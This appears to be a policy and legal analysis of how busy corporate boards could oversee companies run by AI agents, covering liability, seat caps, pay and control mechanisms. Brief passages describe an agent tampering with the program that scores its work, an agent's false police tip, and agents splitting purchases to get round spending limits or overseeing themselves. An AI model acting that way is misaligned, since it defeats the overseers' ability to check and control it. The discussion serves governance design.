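### Rulings and claims in 2026

In the most important recent ruling on oversight, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder case against Boeing's directors on 13 August 2026. A door plug had failed on a Boeing plane during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored warnings about manufacturing and approved production targets that the company could not meet safely.

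Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represents Boeing, explain the reasoning in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. The board had received detailed reports on safety problems and on what management was doing about them. The shareholders treated these reports as red flags, but the judge saw them as signs that the system might be working, and agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that shareholders need fairly extreme facts to get past this stage.

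The ruling may reassure directors who worry that an AI monitoring tool will leave a record of warnings they did not act on. If the tool raises hundreds of minor flags and somebody follows them up, a court is unlikely to treat any one of them as proof of bad faith. Directors therefore have less reason to prefer a tool that raises few flags, but also less reason to read the flags carefully.

A few clear warnings expose directors to more legal risk than many vague ones. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a case in which the court refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work.

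No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Shareholders have since filed claims in federal court in California, including one that accuses Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

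Another suit, from November, concerns Google's parent company, Alphabet. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports the allegation that the board ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. The suit names the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 others. It also links $169.6 billion of share buybacks to risks that investors allegedly never saw, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*.

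No court has yet upheld these accusations, and they concern how humans chose to train AI systems. A claim about what an AI agent did while managing a company would be harder to bring, because the shareholders would have to show that the directors knew what the agent had done.

### Would a director who reads only summaries be liable?

Suppose a director with four board seats uses an AI tool to reduce 600 pages of board papers to two, and AI agents at one of the companies are breaking the law. The table shows what would probably happen in Delaware, judging by cases about human managers.

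| What went wrong | Likely result for the director |
|---|---|
| The summary left the problem out | Not liable, because the director did not know |
| The summary mentioned it, but the director skimmed past it | Probably not liable, because this was careless rather than deliberate |
| The director read a clear warning and did nothing | Possibly liable |
| The board never arranged to hear what the agents were doing | Possibly liable, if the agents were central to the business |

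One case comes fairly close to punishing directors for spending too little time on oversight. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the court let a claim proceed against members of the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts. As Stanford Law School describes it, the court refused to accept the "trappings of oversight" as a defence, so a committee that exists mainly on paper doesn't protect its members from such a claim. But the committee had also received years of specific warnings from auditors about the company's dealings with related parties, so the case doesn't show that too few hours would be enough on their own.

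The bad-faith standard gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system but a much weaker one to study its reports. A director who goes through the agents' logs may find a red flag that a colleague who reads two pages might miss, and must then act on it or risk liability. Deliberately avoiding bad news could itself count as bad faith, but shareholders would struggle to distinguish it from being busy. The Cayman appeal judges in the Weavering case made a similar distinction, which protected two directors who had signed almost anything.

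Stanford Law School suggests that the strongest legal claim against directors over AI would arise if they were told that a design choice, such as switching off permanent logs, would make the system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead anyway. A careful board can avoid this fairly easily by asking for the logs, but that doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

### Who pays?

Delaware's courts once held directors liable for paying too little attention. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. A year later, Delaware let companies adopt **exculpation clauses**, which stop shareholders from recovering money from directors for carelessness, even gross carelessness. These clauses don't cover bad faith, but a director who merely skims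 the board papers of a company with such a clause is unlikely to have to pay damages.

Companies also buy insurance that usually covers directors' legal costs and settlements. In a 2006 study, the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid from their own pockets.

Even large oversight cases tend to end in settlement. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes, and the case survived a motion to dismiss. *Duty of Oversight* reports that it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Insurers paid the settlement. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. A post on Columbia Law School's blog describes this as perhaps the first oversight trial involving a public company director. The defendants settled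 on the second day, so the court issued no judgment.

To see how weak the financial incentive is, multiply the chances of each step:

$$\text{expected cost} = P(\text{disaster}) \times P(\text{claim survives}) \times P(\text{director pays}) \times \text{amount}$$

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a disaster in a given year, one in five of the resulting claims survives a motion to dismiss, and a director pays $1 million personally in one in 20 of those. These numbers are made up, and the last is probably too high. The expected cost is $200 a year, less than a thousandth of the average S&P 500 director's pay for one seat. If directors paid in every case that survived, it would still be only $4,000.

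A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and days of questioning by lawyers, and directors may fear it more than these figures justify. But liability would still give a director who already does the minimum little reason to put in more hours. Suppose 60 hours a year is enough to attend the meetings, approve a reporting system and respond to obvious warnings. In the earlier model of seats and attention, the time per company would fall below 60 hours only at the 18th seat. The law might therefore deter somebody from holding dozens of seats, as in Cayman, but barely affect a director with four or five.

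In 2023, a Delaware court held that the duty also covers officers, who must watch for problems in their own areas and report red flags to the board. If AI agents replace those officers, fewer humans will have a legal reason to pass on bad news, and nobody can sue an agent for staying silent. Directors would then depend more on their own reading, which the law gives them little incentive to do.

### Stricter duties elsewhere

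German law requires more of directors. German courts also defer to business judgments, but Langenbucher explains that directors have the burden of proof and must meet a very high standard for the information they collect. In a landmark case, an executive board relied on a law firm's advice when it raised capital. A partner at the firm, who also sat on the company's supervisory board, had suggested the strategy, and it turned out to be illegal. The court held that the executives should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible, even though they were not lawyers.

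A similar rule for AI would require directors to question an agent's advice and compare it with what they know about the market. Busy directors would have less time for this, and even those with plenty of time might find it difficult, because an AI system's explanation can look convincing while the mistake lies elsewhere.

In the 2011 Centro case, Australia's Federal Court dealt more directly with directors who have too much to read. The directors of a group that owned shopping centres had relied on management and outside auditors, and had approved accounts that wrongly classified well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that each director had to read and understand the accounts, and that the volume of board papers was no excuse, because a board can control what it receives. Under this approach, a director who had read only an AI summary would probably have breached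 the duty. But the outside directors received no fine or ban, so directors who breach even a strict duty may face little punishment.

Directors in many other countries with legal systems based on English law have a broad duty to act in the company's best interests. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this duty as flexible enough to cover decisions to adopt AI, but "rarely enforced".

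### Should courts still defer to directors who rely on AI?

Courts defer to directors because they assume the directors used their own judgment. Langenbucher questions whether that assumption still holds when an AI system did most of the analysis. Suppose a board uses an AI system to predict the share price in the company's initial public offering. The prediction may depend on the company's credit rating, or on the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. Directors could ask a human expert why a factor matters and judge the answer, but an AI system might list factors and weights without explaining why they matter, or give no explanation at all.

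Langenbucher argues that the right level of scrutiny depends on how far the decision is a matter of business judgment and how much of the decision the board hands to the AI. A board that gets a product idea from an AI system clearly still makes its own decision. This is less clear when a board has doubts about the new director an AI system recommends but appoints that person anyway. Langenbucher doesn't propose a new rule and warns that tight regulation would take a powerful tool away from boards.

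Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, think courts should keep deferring to directors only if AI helps them judge and does not judge in their place. Otherwise, they argue, the business judgment rule would protect "abdication". Boards could show real involvement by keeping records of their discussions, having a procedure for strange results, and noting when they disagreed with the AI. Montagnani and Passador also recognize that such records could become a ritual. That danger seems greatest with busy directors, who could ask an AI tool to write the records for them.

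Fagan takes nearly the opposite view. A company that sells automated tax advice might have an AI system that reads new tax rules and updates its own advice. If the system is better at this than human tax specialists, Fagan thinks directors could probably meet their duties without having humans check its work. They would only have to make sure it stayed better, perhaps by confirming the software was up to date.

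A rule that required human approval of each action could protect a company less well than good software would. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and Langenbucher cites studies in which humans and AI together made worse decisions than AI alone.

Unlike a calculator, an agent can be excellent at tax law and still tamper with the program that scores its work. Checking for updates would not be enough, because an update could bring in a model that cheats more often. Fagan also relies on an older Delaware case, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, to argue that managers can trust honest subordinates unless they have a reason not to. In *Caremark*, the court later read that case narrowly and said that boards need a reporting system even before they suspect anything.

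Fagan's approach works best for tasks whose answers a company can check. A tax company, for example, can compare the system's advice with the correct result for a thousand past returns. A company can't check a decision to enter a new country this way, because the result may take years to appear and nobody will know what the alternative would have brought. For decisions like that, Montagnani and Passador have the stronger case.

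The choice of rule would also affect how many seats directors take. If confirming a test result four times a year were enough, a seat would take very few hours, and a director could accept many more. Strine's advice would lead directors to take fewer seats, because they would have to see for themselves how each of their companies uses AI to make money. At a bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, they would look at the process from the viewpoint of both a loan officer and a customer.

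### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight more explicitly than Delaware law does, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

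PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists high-risk areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Managing a company is not in itself a high-risk use. An agent that hired and dismissed shop staff, as Luna does in San Francisco, would probably fall under the employment category if it worked in the EU. One that chose suppliers or negotiated the purchase of a competitor probably would not, even though the purchase could matter far more to shareholders.

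*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also finds that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It argues that the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for agents, because companies use agents for their ability to work largely without humans.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include most software for hiring and managing staff, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

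Once these rules apply, they could strengthen the duty of oversight in Delaware. A US company that used agents to manage staff in Europe without proper human oversight would be breaking the law, and its directors could no longer treat the breach as an ordinary business risk. If they knew about it and did nothing, shareholders would have a much better claim.

But the Act does not require the human overseer to be a director. A company could give the job to an employee or a contractor, and its board might hear about the agents only when that person chose to report something. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee, so the overseer could be as busy as any director.

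## Which changes to seats, pay or board structure could protect the veto?

Fees and the risk of lawsuits give directors little reason to spend more time on any one company, so investors and regulators have mostly tried to limit how many boards a director can sit on. Other reforms would change how companies pay directors, who sits on boards, or which decisions go to the board. Nobody has tested these remedies at a company that AI agents manage, so we can only infer how they would affect the human veto there.

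### Who limits directors' seats

The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis recommend how investors should vote at shareholder meetings. According to Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), ISS opposes directors who sit on more than five public company boards, and chief executives who sit on more than three, including their own. Glass Lewis's 2026 guidelines (hosted by Ameritas) also set the limit at five for most directors, but generally allow executives only one outside board.

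The asset manager Vanguard's limit is lower, at four boards, or two for executives. Vanguard used to state that it "will" vote against directors over the limit, but changed this to "may" for 2026, according to Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026). Its competitor BlackRock left its limits unchanged. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that the firm withheld support from overcommitted directors at 491 companies in the year to June 2026, about 4% of the companies where it voted.

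More companies have also set their own limits on how many boards a director can sit on. Ljungqvist and Raff report that the share of S&P 500 companies with a limit rose from 27% in 2006 to 74% in 2016. In a separate count, *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) puts the share at 68% in 2020 and 86% in 2025. Limits for chief executives have become stricter, and the Society for Corporate Governance (2025) found that 68% of S&P 500 companies now limit their chief executives to one outside board.

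The EU's Capital Requirements Directive (2013) limits directors of significant banks to four non-executive seats, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones. Seats within one group of companies count as a single seat, and supervisors can allow one additional seat.

India's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2015) have limited directors to seven listed companies since April 2020. The newspaper Business Standard reported that only three people sat on the boards of eight or more listed companies when the regulator approved the limit.

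Hong Kong's cap of six seats for independent directors will affect more people. HKEX, which runs the stock exchange, is phasing it in by 2028 (HKEX, 2024). According to the law firm Charltons, 23 people were over the limit at the end of 2023, and they sat on the boards of 181 companies, about 7% of all listed companies. They would have to give up at least 43 seats in total.

### What a cap changes

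Most caps on board seats are too high to affect many directors. *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (Desis, Lomax and Mayberry, 2025) counts the seats that outside directors held at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. The table applies different caps to these figures and treats "six or more" seats as six.

| Most seats allowed | Directors over the cap | Share of all seats they would give up |
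|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 3% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 14% |

ISS's limit of five board seats affects about one outside director in 2,500. Even a cap of four would not affect most busy directors, since almost all of them are under it. Directors with three or more seats make up just under a fifth of all directors but hold more than a third of the seats.

Directors over the limit usually still win re-election. In 2025, the median director with six or more seats received 71% of the vote, compared with 98% for the median director with one. The limits may still discourage people from taking more seats. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of directors with five or more seats fell from 1% to 0.3%, which Desis and colleagues see as a response to investors. But the average number of seats held by S&P 500 directors is the same as a decade ago, so the limits seem to have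 reduced the number of extreme cases without changing much else.

Whether caps improve oversight is less clear. When ISS lowered its limit in 2015, the law firm Allen Matkins objected in a post that ISS had offered no evidence that serving on several boards affects a company's value. Better evidence has appeared since, including Hauser's finding that companies did better after one of their directors lost a seat elsewhere because of a merger. But a cap passes the seat to someone else instead of eliminating it as a merger does, so the result depends on who fills it.

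Suppose, as in the earlier formula for a director's contribution, that each seat a director holds costs each of their companies $\beta$ in lost attention. If a director with $n$ seats gives one up to a person who had $m$, all the companies involved save a combined

$$2\beta\,(n-m-1)$$

minus the value of any talent lost in the exchange. With $\beta$ at $1 million a year, moving a seat from a director with four to a newcomer saves $6 million, so the change is worthwhile unless the newcomer's work is worth over $6 million a year less. If the replacement already has two seats, the saving is only $2 million, and if they have three, it is zero. A cap therefore does most good when companies fill the empty seats with new people, but most appointments go to people who have served on a board before.

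Ljungqvist and Raff warn that a uniform cap on board seats could harm companies whose directors learn something useful on their other boards. *Busy Directors and Firm Life Cycle*, a study of companies in India, also argues against a legal limit. It found that growing and declining companies with busy directors tended to perform better. This is a correlation, though, so it may partly reflect the talent of directors who are in demand.

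A lower cap on board seats would help a veto over AI agents only a little. In the earlier example of a tired reviewer and 100 bad actions among 10,000, a director has a 36% chance of noticing at least one bad action with four seats and a 45% chance with three. If there is only one bad action, the chance stays below 1% either way.

### Why counting seats misses workload

Opponents of Hong Kong's cap on board seats objected that the number of seats a director holds is a poor measure of workload. For example, a retired director with four seats at 250 hours each works 1,000 hours a year, while a finance chief with a 2,400-hour job and one such seat works 2,650. Opponents also argued that the cap would exclude diligent people who had time for more boards. HKEX agreed that some seats take more work than others but kept the cap. It advised directors to check whether a new company's financial year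 ends at the same time as those of their other companies, since all of them could then need attention at once.

Glass Lewis tries to allow for workload. It may consider the size and location of a director's other companies, the director's roles on those boards, attendance, and any seats at large private companies. A company can argue for an exception. BlackRock (2026) also wants directors to have enough capacity for unforeseen events. That spare capacity could matter a lot if the same faulty software update reached several of a director's companies.

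A board could go further and set a limit in hours. Each director would list the hours they expect to spend on every job in their busiest month, and show that they could still handle a crisis at one company. Directors would be estimating their own hours, though, and those estimates would be harder to check than their listed seats.

Even seat counts can be inaccurate. ISS-Corporate's *Too Many Hats* found that a few independent directors in mainland China and Taiwan exceeded the legal limits, perhaps because they had left out seats in other markets. HKEX proposed that each board's nomination committee publish a yearly assessment of every director's time and contribution. This would make false estimates harder to maintain, but committee members might be lenient with colleagues who may later assess them.

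### Paying for time or results

Shapira and colleagues think that fixed retainers make directors less willing to add meetings. Companies could instead pay a smaller retainer and an hourly rate for review work. In the earlier model of seats and attention, a director with $n$ seats who also earns $w$ dollars an hour adds hours at each company until

$$\frac{50{,}000}{h} + w = 0.8\,nh$$

Without hourly pay, a director with three seats spends 144 hours a year on each company. At $500 an hour, the director spends 282. If each company also cuts the retainer from $336,000 to $195,000, its total pay to the director stays about the same. A fourth seat would then add about $95,000 to the director's net gain instead of $205,000, which would make extra seats less tempting.

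However, the director would be about $111,000 a year worse off and might resign unless the companies paid more. If only one of the three companies changed its pay, the director would cut the time given to each of the other two from 144 hours to about 85. These figures depend on the model's made-up costs, but a real company that pays for directors' attention could also draw it away from companies that do not.

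Hourly pay also rewards time rather than care. A director could bill ten hours for a report that takes two, or spend all ten questioning trivial decisions. A company could reduce this risk by paying only for defined work, such as checking a random sample of the agents' logs and writing a one-page summary.

Paying directors for results would require them to own far more shares than most do. For a $10 million mistake to cost a director $50,000, they would need to own 0.5% of the company, or $5 million in shares at a $1 billion company. Large holdings could also tempt directors to hide a problem until they had sold their shares. Making them keep the shares for several years after leaving the board would help, but fewer people would then want the job. A bonus for each refusal would be worse, because directors could earn it by blocking good decisions.

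### Full-time directors

A full-time director has about 500 hours a quarter, enough to spend three minutes on each of 10,000 agent actions. Shapira and colleagues interviewed one director who wanted boards to follow constantly updated dashboards daily or even hourly, which would be a full-time job. Another director they interviewed suggested hiring professional directors in their 40s instead of people who have retired from running companies.

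Shapira and colleagues object that such directors would understand each issue better but would be worse at choosing between issues, because they lack a former chief executive's experience. This may matter less if the board's main task is to check AI agents, since knowing how to read logs could be more useful than having run a company before such agents were in use.

Independence is harder to protect. A full-time director who angers the people behind the agents could lose their whole income, while a part-time director with four seats can afford to lose one. Companies could offer a single long term with no reappointment, which seems to have made Chinese directors more willing to dissent. But a director who works at a company every day for six years may come to think like its managers.

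Making every director full-time would also be expensive. If each earned $1 million, a board of ten would cost about three times as much as it does now. One or two full-time directors would be cheaper, but on a board of ten they would still have to persuade at least four part-time colleagues to get a majority. A company could instead hire a few analysts who report only to the outside directors. The analysts would not need votes, and only those directors could dismiss them.

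### Firms that supply boards

The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed a bigger change in *Boards-R-Us* (2014). They would let shareholders elect a firm, called a board service provider, in place of individual directors. The firm would assign its own people and could bring in an accountant, engineer or lawyer when a decision required one. It could spread the cost of training and software across many clients. It would also have a public reputation and more money than any individual to pay for its mistakes.

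If a firm held the board seats at a company that AI agents manage, it could have analysts read the logs every day and use what it learned from a fault at one client to protect the others. One well-prepared director would also not have to persuade colleagues who had not studied the problem. The Cayman firms that supply fund directors already work partly like this, although their people still hold the seats as individuals.

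A board firm might also become too friendly to the managers who help it win clients, a complaint critics have long made about auditors. If three or four firms served most large companies, one firm's mistake could weaken the veto at hundreds of them. Bainbridge and Henderson expect reputation and liability to keep these firms careful, but those incentives work best for failures the public can see.

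To let firms serve as directors, Delaware would have to drop its rule that directors must be natural persons. But a firm could then use AI agents for nearly all of its checking and have one partner sign the conclusions. Lawmakers who wanted to preserve a human veto would have to require named people at the firm to make the final decision, and find a way to test whether they did.

### A short list of reserved decisions

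Boards already reserve large decisions for their own approval. A board overseeing AI agents could also reserve irreversible actions and any change to the agents' rules, underlying model or logs. Changes to the agents need board approval because they can make all the other limits useless.

Suppose the list produces 20 decisions a quarter. A director with four seats has 15 hours for this company, or 45 minutes for each decision. If the list covers 80% of potentially disastrous actions, and the extra time lets the director recognise half of those, the chance of spotting a disastrous action is 40%, compared with about 1% from random reading. The 80% and the half are guesses, but the list could be far less accurate and still do better than random reading. The director would not have to give up any seats.

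The main weakness of a list is that it can leave gaps, like the one that allowed Claude's false police tip. An agent could also split one $5 million purchase into a hundred small orders, perhaps without intending to avoid the limit. The board could limit total spending with each supplier and make agents wait before taking any kind of action the board has not already allowed. This would close more gaps but also stop more actions that are harmless.

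Each reserved decision would trigger an **automatic pause**, in which the action waits until the board approves it. If directors are too busy to respond, nothing happens, whereas under an ordinary veto the agents would go ahead. Let $p$ be the share of these decisions that are bad, $s$ the chance that the board stops a bad one, $H$ the harm a bad one does and $D$ the cost of delaying a good one. Pausing is worthwhile if

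$$H > \frac{(1-p)D}{ps}$$

If 1% of decisions are bad, the board stops half of those, and each delay costs $10,000, a pause is worthwhile only for decisions that could do at least about $2 million of harm, which would exclude almost everything a small shop does.

Delays would be long if the agents had to wait for the next quarterly meeting, so two or three directors could take turns on call. But a busy director who is holding up the company will feel pressure to approve quickly, so a pause could produce more rubber-stamping than it prevents. The board could require at least two directors to write a sentence explaining why they approved, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal. It could also make the agents' general authority expire every quarter unless the board renews it. The agents could keep doing routine work, such as paying staff, after that authority expired, so that the company wouldn't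 shut down by accident.

### Testing whether directors notice

Boards could measure their directors' attention by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the board papers and counting how many the directors catch. Airports similarly test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An outside auditor could write the flawed proposals, and a trusted person, such as the company secretary, would stop any that the board approved from being carried out.

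Such tests measure how likely directors are to recognise a bad decision, while seat caps use the number of seats as a rough proxy for it. A director with four seats who finds most of the planted flaws may be worth keeping, while one with a single seat who finds none probably isn't. The tests could also improve directors' attention by making flaws less rare, as the earlier visual search experiment suggests. If a board considers 40 decisions a quarter and 1% are bad, it will see about one bad decision every seven or eight months. Adding four planted ones each quarter would raise the share to 10%.

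It would take a while to get clear results. A board that received eight test cases a year and normally noticed half of such flaws could easily find anywhere from two to six. But missing all eight would be important evidence, because a board that normally noticed more than about 31% of flaws would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

Directors have strong reasons to resist being tested. The tests take meeting time, and directors who know that some papers are fake may trust management less. A bad score could help shareholders in a lawsuit, since it would suggest that directors knew they weren't checking properly. Investors could ask companies to disclose only that they run such tests, or lawmakers could keep the scores out of court. Either step would make boards more willing to run tests but would also hide failures from the people the board is supposed to serve.

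Directors might learn to recognise test cases by their style. The auditor could reduce this risk by basing the cases on agents' real mistakes at other companies. The cases should also go through whatever AI tool prepares the directors' summaries, since the tool may omit the flaw before a human sees the papers.

### Should boards have better experts or fewer duties?

In ECGI's *Institutional Failures, AI and Corporate Governance*, Steve Kourabas and Cheng-Yun Tsang argue that the right person must oversee a company's AI and must be able to do so properly. They want boards to have access to both people who understand the AI system and people who understand the decision it contributed to. If an agent proposes buying a food supplier, for example, the board would need advice on how the agent reached its conclusion and on whether the supplier is a good business. Outside AI auditors would carry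 out regular checks and occasional extra ones, and directors would have to declare that the company used AI and commit to verifying its output.

Appointing AI specialists to the board would help with the lack of knowledge that fewer seats can't fix. However, companies are reluctant to let outsiders examine their algorithms, as Kourabas and Tsang acknowledge. There may also be too few suitable specialists, so the same people would join many boards and become busy too. Shapira and colleagues add that specialists may be worse than generalists at setting priorities. Kourabas and Tsang would also accept expert advice from outside the board, but Shapira and colleagues warn that once an adviser's contract ends, no director may feel responsible for the issue.

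Shapira and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want regulators to stop requiring boards to oversee particular subjects, and to consider removing existing requirements. Each regulator has good reasons for wanting the board's attention, but none sees how its demands crowd out the others. Under their proposal, a privacy regulator would tell a company to protect users' data and let the company decide whether the board, a committee or an executive should be in charge. Courts could still hold directors responsible afterwards if they had ignored a critical risk.

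Shapira and colleagues doubt that boards can solve the problem by adding meetings, members or committees. More meetings are hard to schedule, and a board that met every two weeks could turn into a second management team. A larger board spends more time hearing everyone's views. A new committee may not pass problems on to the full board. At SolarWinds, shareholders alleged that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not raised the subject with the full board in the two years before the breach was discovered. Shapira and colleagues compare AI monitoring, which adds warnings but no meeting time, to widening a motorway that leads to a crowded toll booth.

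This is a good argument against a law requiring boards to approve long lists of AI decisions, because directors would probably approve them without much thought. But the advice assumes that a company has human executives who can take over what the board gives up. If AI agents manage the company, they might choose who oversees them, or oversee themselves. Rules about conduct also cover only harm to outsiders and breaches of the law, so an agent that legally wastes shareholders' money would break none of them.

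One compromise would remove most board duties but keep the short list of reserved decisions and the human power to stop the agents. Many boards also have a lead independent director, who is supposed to represent the outside directors when an executive chairs the board but often can only advise on the agenda. Shapira and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose whether this director can set the agenda, an inexpensive change that would fit with the compromise. A director with that power could make sure that a worrying report about the agents reached the board, even if management preferred to discuss something else.

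Companies may not make these changes voluntarily. Shapira and colleagues point out that an overloaded board is less likely to challenge the chief executive, who may therefore be happy to leave it overloaded. A company that admits its directors can't keep up also looks worse than competitors that stay quiet. Large investors could reduce this disadvantage by asking all companies the same questions at once.

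### Overseers from outside the board

AI developers have started letting outsiders watch their work from inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can remove narrow parts of their reports but can't stop them from publishing.

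OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They can publish their own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors examine companies that build AI, not companies that AI agents manage, but a similar arrangement could help a busy board. Six full-time assessors would work about 12,000 hours a year, nearly five times as many as ten directors at 250 hours each. They could read logs between meetings and would probably understand them better than most directors would. A small listed company couldn't afford six assessors, but 40 companies using the same agents could share a team.

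A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. A company could end such an arrangement when the findings became embarrassing, or define the assessors' task so narrowly that they never saw the worst problems. Few organisations can do this work, and METR already serves both developers, so a problem that its methods miss could go undetected at both.

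The right to publish makes assessors harder to ignore, since investors would notice if the reports stopped. A company's board could strengthen the assessors' position by signing their contract itself, so that neither management nor the supplier of the agents could end it. The board should also receive every report in full on the day the assessors finish it, because redactions and delays that are reasonable for the public could leave directors unaware of a problem while the agents are still making it worse.
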